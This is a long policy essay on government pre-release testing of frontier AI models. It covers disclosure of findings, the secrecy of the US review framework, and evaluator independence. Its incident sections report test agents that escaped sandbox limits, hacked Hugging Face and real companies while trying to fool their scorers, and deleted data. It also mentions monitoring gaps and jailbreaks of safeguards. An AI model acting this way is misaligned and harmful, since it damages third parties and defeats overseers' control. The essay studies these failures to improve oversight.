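Very few customers can test a frontier model for weapons risks, so a bank or a school district has to rely on someone else's judgement. It has good reason to discount a developer's claims about its own product, but less reason to discount a government's. If customers learn that a government tested the model but not what the testers found, the developer gains credibility from the government's involvement whatever the result.

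A passed review gives a company cover only if customers don't ask for the findings and the reviewer stays quiet when the company overstates them. Officials also have a reputation to protect, because they would be embarrassed too if a model they had tested caused a disaster. How much cover the company gets therefore depends mostly on what the reviewer publishes.

### How companies describe the tests

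An early example shows how an accurate statement can mislead. When Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, its launch post mentioned "joint pre-deployment testing" by the American and British institutes. The post gave none of the institutes' results and moved directly to Anthropic's own conclusion that its existing safety standard was still appropriate for the model.

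Four weeks later, the institutes reported that publicly known jailbreaks had got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. They added that other developers' models had the same weakness, and called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. Anthropic may not have had the final results when it wrote the post, but a customer who read only the post could easily have thought that two governments were satisfied with the safeguards.

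Companies have been much more candid in some later documents. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-5.6 that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, and Anthropic printed the institute's own account of how it had broken the safeguards in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would have left both out. Printing the reviewer's own words is the better practice, because the company can't soften them.

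Claims about American testing are harder to check. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers thought the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but at the time CAISI had published nothing that readers could compare with that claim. CBS News reported in September that the new US framework doesn't require the government or the companies to publish results, or even to disclose that a review took place. Sam Altman called the government's review of GPT-6 Astra "productive", which could describe a review with almost any finding.

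Officials can overstate a review too. The British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) ruled out designating any system as "safe", because the available methods might not justify such a firm conclusion, and it left release decisions to developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went well beyond that when he announced that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. CAISI has no power to approve anything, and few customers would know that the word "approve" came from the department that runs export controls.

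### What a pass proves

Neither institute formally passes or fails a model. But to a customer, a model has in effect passed if the company releases it after government testing. The more often a flawed model would get the same result, the less that result should reassure the customer.

Suppose 30% of new models have a serious flaw, and two reviewers each pass 95% of the sound ones. The lax reviewer also passes 85% of the flawed models, while the strict one passes only 20% of them. For every 1,000 models, of which 300 are flawed, the results would be:

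| | Lax reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models that pass | 255 | 60 |
| Sound models that pass | 665 | 665 |
| Chance that a model that passed is flawed | 255/920 ≈ 28% | 60/725 ≈ 8% |
| Chance that a model that failed is flawed | 45/80 ≈ 56% | 240/275 ≈ 87% |

A pass from the lax reviewer lowers the chance of a serious flaw only from 30% to about 28%, while a pass from the strict reviewer lowers it to about 8%. An outsider who sees only that a model passed cannot tell which reviewer tested it.

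Publishing the failures, even without technical detail, would make it much easier for outsiders to tell a lax reviewer from a strict one. Suppose an outsider knows that a reviewer tested ten models and passed all ten. The lax reviewer, which passes 92% of models, would do this about 43% of the time (0.92^10). The strict one, which passes 72.5%, would do it about 4% of the time (0.725^10). The result is therefore about eleven times as likely if the reviewer is lax. But the outsider needs to know how many models the reviewer tested, because ten announced passes could also come from a strict reviewer that tested 14 models and failed four.

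Retesting can make a strict reviewer's final results look the same as a lax one's, because a reviewer that sends flawed models back to be fixed may eventually pass every model. The useful figure is therefore how many models had a serious flaw when the reviewer first tested them. CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations without giving that figure.

### Edelman's study of online trust seals

Buyers had a similar problem with websites in the early 2000s. Organisations such as TRUSTe let a site display a seal if it met certain privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether the seals were a reliable sign that a site could be trusted. He compared lists of certified sites with 2006 data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their emails to check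 for spyware and spam.

SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites it had tested. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. If the certifier checks very little, a dubious site can get the seal about as easily as a good one, so dubious sites are over-represented among applicants. BBBOnline's competing seal had somewhat stricter requirements, and the sites it certified were slightly more trustworthy than average.

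The study doesn't show that getting a seal made any site worse. Certified sites also differed from the rest in other ways, since a site that sells things and collects addresses has more opportunities to misbehave than one that does neither. Edelman partly addressed this by comparing only complex commercial sites, and the gap remained. Another limitation is that TRUSTe mainly certified privacy policies, and a site can honestly disclose an unpleasant practice in its policy, so SiteAdvisor was measuring something related but different.

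Adverse selection among developers is probably weak in AI. All five large developers with announced agreements send models to CAISI, so a review does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Selection is more likely within a company, because it can choose which models to submit and which findings to mention. The contrast between TRUSTe and BBBOnline applies more directly, because it suggests a certificate's value depends on how much the certifier checks.

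TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked certified sites every year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, later alleged that the company had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 in 2014. The seals had been on display for years by then, and ordinary customers couldn't have discovered the missing checks.

### CAISI stops publishing

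On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The officials were worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some in the administration also thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, so a dispute over which group should do the work may have contributed to the pause. CAISI was expected to go on testing models internally.

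Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. His office made the letter public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd accepted the administration's security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked only that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible", arguing that outside researchers build on its findings.

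All his examples came from CAISI's work on Chinese models, including an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 1 May. If CAISI resumed publishing results only for foreign models, buyers would read about the flaws of Chinese models and could take the lack of published results for American ones to mean they had done well.

The pause in publication outlasted the reason first given for it, at least if that reason is read narrowly. The White House finished the framework at the start of August, but the Associated Press reported in November that the unit, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its safety research. Members of Congress had been asking why it wasn't publishing since August. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

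Some of CAISSI's work is public. It helped write the October guidance on agents that exceed their instructions. At the end of October, the data company Scale AI also published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions, whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The best models got about 67% right. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway.

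That finding about models in general is useful, and it shows that CAISI can still contribute to public research through a partner. But to check a company's claim about a particular model, a customer would need a report on that model before its release.

### The unpublished framework

The White House has not published the framework either. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

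The large developers therefore know rules that their customers and smaller competitors don't. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. Without the text, customers who hear about a review have to guess how much it is worth, though companies that have read the framework know.

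Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, according to its account of the suit, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them blanked out, though the names of two officials involved in the discussions were visible.

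The two sides then reached an agreement on what the government would look for, but it produced nothing. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, "despite an agreement" struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), based on the government's letter and index, sets out what they were:

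- the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the framework
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a model early

The government's grounds for withholding the framework don't fit easily with what Constantin reported in August. One is Exemption 1, which covers information that officials have properly classified for national security. The framework may contain classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. But the government also claimed that it could not release any part of the seven pages separately, which is hard to believe because the document presumably includes definitions and deadlines.

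It also relied on Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberation and communications with the president. Courts generally don't let an agency use the protection for deliberation to hide a final policy it is applying, though the protection for presidential communications can cover final documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims, and no release of the framework was known as of early December.

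In explaining why it withheld the 28 messages, the government said that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted. Critics had worried that a developer could use early access to reward good customers. The use of customer lists doesn't prove that this happened, because power companies and hospitals are customers too, and a developer can most quickly give access to organisations it already serves. But an organisation with no commercial tie to the developer may have had little chance of becoming a trusted partner.

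### The case for secrecy

Some of this information should stay secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests, with the questions held back so that models can't learn them in advance. A published threshold would also let a developer aim for a score just below it. Foreign hackers could use a list of trusted partners to choose which companies to break into for early access to a powerful model.

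Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework's real use is intelligence, because it gives the government a head start on what is coming, which could matter for both cyber attack and defence. The article also argues that attempts to certify a model as safe are unlikely to achieve much, since nobody yet fully understands how these models work. Secrecy would be reasonable for a review meant to gather intelligence. But such a review would give customers almost no information about whether the model was safe to buy, so a company should not be able to present it as evidence of safety.

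Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials must hide details that could help an attacker, but objects to hiding relatively harmless ones, such as the definition of a covered model and the criteria for evaluation. Secrecy about those invites suspicion that officials cleared or restricted a company because of its political connections. This would hurt honest reviewers and careful companies, since neither could show that the suspicion was wrong.

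UK AISI's reports are decent evidence that a reviewer can publish a good deal without helping attackers much. It has named models such as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, reported their results on simulated attacks, and disclosed that it found universal jailbreaks without publishing them. It has also explained where its testing was short or incomplete. Learning that a jailbreak existed might have encouraged some attackers, but experienced attackers already assume that one does.

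UK AISI chooses what to publish, and outsiders don't know how many of its tests go unreported or how many findings it leaves out. Even so, readers can compare OpenAI's or Anthropic's claims about British testing with something the testers wrote. They usually can't do that for claims about American testing since June 2026.

### What a pass is worth in court

Medical devices give the clearest guide to how much legal protection a federal review can provide. A 1976 statute stops states from imposing device requirements that differ from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this blocks many injury claims over devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved through its full process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused the same protection to a device cleared by a faster route, in which the FDA checks only whether a device is equivalent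 to one already on the market. The Court noted that full approval took an average of 1,200 hours of review, while the faster route took 20.

A CAISI review is much closer to the faster route, but weaker in one respect, because no statute gives it any effect on lawsuits. A developer could still tell a jury that it took reasonable care by submitting its model to outside experts. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as relevant but not conclusive evidence of care, and a voluntary test would probably count for less.

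A review can also hurt the company in court. If testers reported a serious jailbreak before release and the company did nothing, an injured person could use the report to show that the company knew of the danger. This gives a developer a reason to fix what the testers find, but also to want as little as possible in writing.

### Relief from state rules

A company gains most if a state accepts a federal review in place of its own requirements, as OpenAI asked California to do in 2025. California's SB 53 allows a much narrower substitution. A state office may accept a federal standard for reporting serious incidents in place of the state's, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Signing a testing agreement with CAISI would not meet that condition. The law also requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk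 assessments.

Two more California bills, which became law in September 2026, concern private checks on AI. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to recognise private organisations that would certify AI models. Its early text would have made it easier for developers of certified models to defend themselves against personal injury claims. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct.

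Legislators amended both bills before passing them, so the early texts don't reliably show what a company can now claim. The claim that SB 813 protects a certified developer from lawsuits is true only if a section of the signed act provides that protection. The bills were also designed around private auditors, so it is not clear that a test by CAISI or UK AISI would give a developer any benefit under them.

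If a state offers legal protection, that protection should depend on what the reviewer found. Protecting a developer whose model passed a lax review would remove one of the developer's main reasons to look for flaws the reviewer missed.

### What a pass is worth in sales

The commercial value is harder to measure because no published study compares sales of reviewed and unreviewed models, and nearly all leading American models have had some government testing. But a reviewed product is easier for a purchasing officer to defend if something goes wrong, which is a personal reason to prefer it. This is especially true in government, where it is hard to blame one agency for trusting another.

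A review done for one purpose may be irrelevant to a buyer with another. A benefits office that wants a model to answer claimants' questions needs to know whether the answers are correct and whether the system protects private data. The classified benchmark measures whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, so the office could not learn either from a good result. The buyer should ask what the reviewer tested before giving the review any weight.

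Consumer law sets some limits on what sellers can claim. The FTC can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices by several leading AI companies. The investigation is not known to cover claims about government testing, though the agency has the power to investigate them. SB 53 goes further and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a frontier model, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

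Neither law would easily catch the most common problem, a true statement that a government tested the model. The FTC would have to show that customers took that statement to mean more, and would struggle to prove what the testers had concluded if the government kept their conclusions secret.

### A workable rule on disclosure

Software security already has a well-tested way of deciding what to publish and when. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline stops a company from keeping a flaw secret by never fixing it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced its reports within about a week of making them, naming only the product, its maker and the dates.

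Reviewers of AI models could do much the same:

| When to publish | What to publish |
|---|---|
| On the day of release | That the review took place; the version, dates, access and risks tested; how many serious flaws the testers found and how many remain |
| After a fix, or after 90 days | How each flaw worked in general terms, what the company changed and whether a retest succeeded |
| Not at all while still in use | Test questions, working attacks, intelligence about real weapons programmes |

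In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that UK AISI could still jailbreak, and admitted on the day of release that serious flaws remained. Such an admission may seem reckless, but both companies chose to make it. The 90-day deadline would sometimes be too short, since a class of jailbreaks can be much harder to fix than a bug in a program. A reviewer should be able to extend the deadline if it publicly announces the extension. The review's general rules, such as who can apply and how officials choose trusted partners, could be public from the start.

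What companies say about a passed review needs its own rule, and other regulators have had such rules for decades. If the FDA clears a device through its faster route, the company may not suggest that the device has official approval. A company selling shares to the American public must state in its prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not approved them. Both rules exist because customers tend to infer more from an official process than it justifies.

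A developer could also agree, as a condition of early testing, not to describe a model as "approved", "cleared" or "certified" unless a law gives the reviewer that power. An acceptable statement, with invented details, would be: "CAISSI tested this version for cyber misuse over 12 working days and found two serious flaws. We have fixed one. CAISSI did not test for other risks and does not approve models." The reviewer should be free to correct the company in public if the statement is wrong.

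The White House could adopt most of this without new legislation. But CNA reported that under the White House's December timetable for the companies' own audits, the companies promised to announce a process for internal controls, not to publish the auditors' findings. Until a reviewer publishes its findings, a customer should give a company's claim of government testing about as much weight as the company's account of its own tests.

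## Security risks that arise before release or after it

Critics object that a review timed to public release comes at the wrong moment. Even a reviewer with plenty of access and influence usually starts work when a company is nearly ready to sell a model. By then the company's staff may have been using it for months. After the launch, the company keeps changing the model, its tools and its filters.

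Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst accidents could happen while a model is still in internal use, for example if the model corrupted the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to odd behaviour, and a test of the finished model reveals little about that. Apollo wants to place its own staff inside AI companies, so it would gain if they accepted this argument.

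Attackers could also steal a model before its release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April the company put a security drive ahead of other work, partly because it thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview to partners the same month.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards, as testers usually do when measuring ability, and it meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

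OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about a check that OpenAI's version of that program did not contain.

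Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review that begins with a planned release would not have covered it. Even the compulsory review in the American AI Security Act would apparently have missed it, because that bill also times its review from a model's first release.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that OpenAI was about to put on public sale, played a smaller part. British and American officials had both examined GPT-5.6, and its review overlapped with the trouble inside the company:

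| 2026 | Review and release of GPT-5.6 | Inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI is starting to show the model to US officials | A team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 26–27 June | Limited release begins at officials' request | Agents take administrator control of an internal service; staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 8–9 July | Officials reportedly clear the model, and OpenAI releases it | Agents get back onto the internet after OpenAI's first repairs |
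| 11–13 July | The model is on public sale | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | | OpenAI notices the agents and links them to the break-in |

An official who had asked in June about accidents in internal testing might have learned of the problem. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know what the agents' messages meant, so they might have honestly reassured the official instead.

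Testing the public version more thoroughly would probably not have helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If a model attacked infrastructure in 5% of internal runs and 0.05% of runs as customers use it, a reviewer testing the customer version would need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack.

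The most preventable failure was that OpenAI did not run its monitoring system, which read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the system after studying the incident. Still, an outsider could have found the gap by asking which tests had no monitoring, without predicting what the agents would do.

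There is little independent evidence on prevention. Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set a date range starting on 26 June, and nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. The account of the warning signs in May therefore comes only from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's breaches during testing

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found a fourth case in August. All four happened in exercises built by an outside partner, the testing company Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

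| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real |

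Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before a release, so the safety testing itself caused the harm. A government review of the finished models could not have prevented breaches that happened during testing. But a careful reader of the January records could have found the open connection, and closing it would probably have prevented the other three breaches. Brundage and colleagues include testing logs in the access they expect at their second level of assurance, which is one good reason for a reviewer to ask for them.

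A reviewer might also have found the models' willingness to do harm, but Anthropic concedes that its own pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe. That auditing had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the targets were real. UK AISI brought out a similar tendency in Mythos 5, but only through unauthorised actions on the live internet.

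Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had treated the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model still took offensive actions until that evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, but its first account was noticeably more favourable to its own product.

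### Models that a review may never reach

The period before release matters most for open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, because the developer cannot fix or recall the copies afterward. Governments also have the least access to these models before release. The Chinese open-weight models that CAISI is known to have assessed, such as DeepSeek's, were already public. American export controls can do little about a model made abroad, and a foreign developer has less to fear from the informal pressure that worked on OpenAI.

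American developers can also decline government testing. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House's September accord on safety controls but have no announced testing agreement with CAISI. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

These gaps limit how much time a delay can provide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If open-weight models catch up 120 days after a closed model is ready to use, and a software flaw takes 90 days to patch everywhere, defenders who get the closed model on the first day have 30 days to find flaws that can be patched in time. If a government test delays their access by 30 days, only the flaws they find on the day they get the model can be patched in time.

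The actual gap for hacking could be longer or shorter. Holding back a closed model may also slow its imitators, since some of them train on its answers. But a rival's closed model can arrive sooner, as one did about three months after Mythos Preview.

Reviews have some value even against models that governments can't test. If a government tests a closed model and finds that it can attack industrial control systems, officials have a rough forecast of what models that anyone can download may be able to do four months later. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

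### Earlier access and continuing checks

Supporters of pre-release review can answer that it was meant to be only one layer of protection. Release is still a sensible time to check for misuse, because that is when the public, including criminals, gets the model. Government access also need not be limited to that point, since the June 2026 order lets a developer ask about a model still in development, and CAISI's agreements cover assessment after release.

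Starting earlier can also make a problem easier to fix. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to fool its training process, so it discarded three days of training and changed the exercises responsible. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had risen during a training run that contributed to its research model. Someone tracking this in May could have raised the alarm. A tester who gets only the finished model has to find the same behaviour from scratch.

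The main drawback of more testing is that it creates more opportunities for accidents. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal the test environment by default, check the seal before each evaluation and monitor the agents as they work. These precautions are sensible, but they take up some of a reviewer's limited time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

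The most ambitious proposal is to give outside evaluators desks inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-level access. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model design details, and METR can say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified.

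Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

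On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for less.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But those inspectors work for the government and the bank can't dismiss them, whereas an embedded evaluator stays only as long as the company agrees. Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about how this can affect a report. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they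 admit that this affected how they drafted and redacted theirs, though they stand by their conclusions.

It is hard to say whether evaluators inside OpenAI would have prevented the July attack. OpenAI's own staff saw some of the signs and let the tests continue, and a few outsiders could easily have missed those signs among tens of thousands of agents. The evaluators would also have had no power to stop a test. Their best chance of preventing the attack would have been to hear about the agent that reached the internet in May and keep asking about it until someone senior paid attention.

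### Reporting incidents

The events of July are good evidence for telling other companies about incidents quickly. Anthropic started looking for breaches because OpenAI had publicly disclosed an incident, and it found its first three within two days. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The January breach had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

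METR wants independent investigators to look into serious incidents, much as accident investigators do after a plane crash (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). They would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address it. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests publishing the basic facts sooner. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four breaches for an initial eight weeks.

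So far the companies have mostly chosen what to disclose, though some states now require them to report critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A useful reporting rule would also cover near misses inside the company. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission about six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported this then, Anthropic might have checked its own tests in June.

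### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of four layers of control. At the meeting on 3 December they agreed dates for each, as CNA (2026) reported:

| Layer | Its job | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or reaching systems unexpectedly | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
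| Internal team | Check that the controls work and get faults fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Committee of independent directors | Oversee the other layers | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord applies to training as well as use, so on paper it covers the internal models that a pre-release review misses. An auditor who did the job properly could also have found the monitoring gap that contributed to the July incidents at both companies. OpenAI had not monitored the tests in question, and Anthropic generally checked only a sample of test records afterwards. The auditor would have needed a list of tests and a list of monitors, but no classified knowledge or new way to measure danger.

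But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the Gujarat study showed how badly that can distort what auditors report. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. It sets no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor.

### What to check about timing

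To judge a review, it helps to compare the date the reviewer first got the model with the date the company's staff first used it. A reviewer who gets access three weeks before launch is late if employees have already been running agents on the model for months. The date the reviewer's access ends matters too, because access that ends at launch leaves later changes unexamined.

The report should say whether the review covered the company's internal use of its models. If it did, the reviewer should have seen a list of the unreleased models in use, which of their tests and tasks were monitored live, and any recent incidents, including ones the company considered minor. A reviewer who saw only the customer version could not have learned much about the risks that led to the July break-in.

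There should be a written rule for when to test a model again. The trigger in the American AI Security Act is a "substantially modified" version, but a company and a reviewer could easily disagree about what that means. More specific triggers would be a new tool that lets the model act on outside systems, a weaker filter, a large rise in test scores, or a serious incident with a related model. The last trigger would have required retesting GPT-5.6 in July, less than two weeks after its public release.

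## Two reviews assessed step by step: OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Anyone with the public documents can score a review by answering eight questions about it. A yes earns 2 points, a partial yes 1 and a no 0. If the documents don't contain the answer, the assessor writes "not disclosed" instead of 0, because a reviewer may have retested a flaw without making that public.

| Question | Why it matters | What earns a 2 |
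|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the reviewer independent? | A company's chosen reviewer may go easy on it | The reviewer picks the tests and writes the conclusions; the company neither pays nor appoints it |
| 2. Was access deep enough? | A refusal can hide what a model can do | Testers can switch safeguards off, and can tell a model that fails from one that holds back |
| 3. Was there enough time? | Patient attackers find what short tests miss | Testers report no important work cut short |
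| 4. Did the tests cover the main risks? | Testers seldom find a danger they didn't look for | Tests of cyber, biological and chemical abilities, of safeguards, and of actions nobody asked for |
| 5. Were findings fixed and retested? | A report protects nobody until someone acts on it | The change and the result of the retest are on record |
| 6. Could a bad result delay release? | A company can't fix every flaw by launch day | A known rule ties a serious finding to a delay |
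| 7. Were results published? | Customers otherwise learn only that a test took place | The main findings and limits are public by release day |
| 8. Did testing continue after release? | Companies keep changing their models | The reviewer tests the released version too |

The total is best given as a range, with each "not disclosed" counted as 0 at the lower end and 2 at the upper end.

### The joint evaluation of o1

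OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. US AISI, the American institute that later became CAISI, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had each tested the model before its release. Their joint report describes their methods and results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The testers evaluated o1 mostly as an agent. Their software gave the model a task and some tools, ran each command it wrote and showed it the result, until it finished or ran out of steps. Staff first ran o1 on practice tasks and read the records by hand to see whether bugs were hurting its performance. They then ran the full set of tests, fixed more problems and ran the full set again.

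On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, o1 solved 18 at least once in ten attempts, while the best of four comparison models solved 14. UK AISI used a different set of 47 tasks, 32 of them private. On those rated for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. The three Cybench puzzles that only o1 solved were all in cryptography, so the two sets probably measured somewhat different skills. An institute working alone could have reported that o1 was clearly ahead or slightly behind, depending on which set it used.

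The report also mistakenly gives o1's score on tasks that suit someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity as 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results. There were only 13 such tasks, so the difference is about one task. Readers can catch the mistake because the institutes published both figures.

In biology, US AISI gave o1 questions from five categories of practical laboratory work. Without software tools, the model did worse than human experts in four of them. When it had tools and was scored on its most common answer over 20 tries, it matched the experts at planning molecular cloning, although that category had only 33 questions. The institutes write that an expert-level score calls for further work, such as studying people who use the model in a laboratory. They had no such study, and US AISI was uncertain what the scores meant for real-world risk. UK AISI withheld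 its biology results.

Both institutes acknowledged limits to their work. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so a better-adjusted version might have scored higher. UK AISI had too little time to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Only two of its cyber tasks were at expert level, and none were at the level of state hackers. The tests measured the model's abilities, not its safeguards, and the version tested lacked some safeguards planned for release.

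The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before release, but warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe or appropriate to release. OpenAI's own rule, stated in the model's system card, allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place (OpenAI, 2024). An alarming result from the institutes could have raised that rating, but OpenAI would have decided whether it did.

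### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level for cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards, and released it two days after the announcement.

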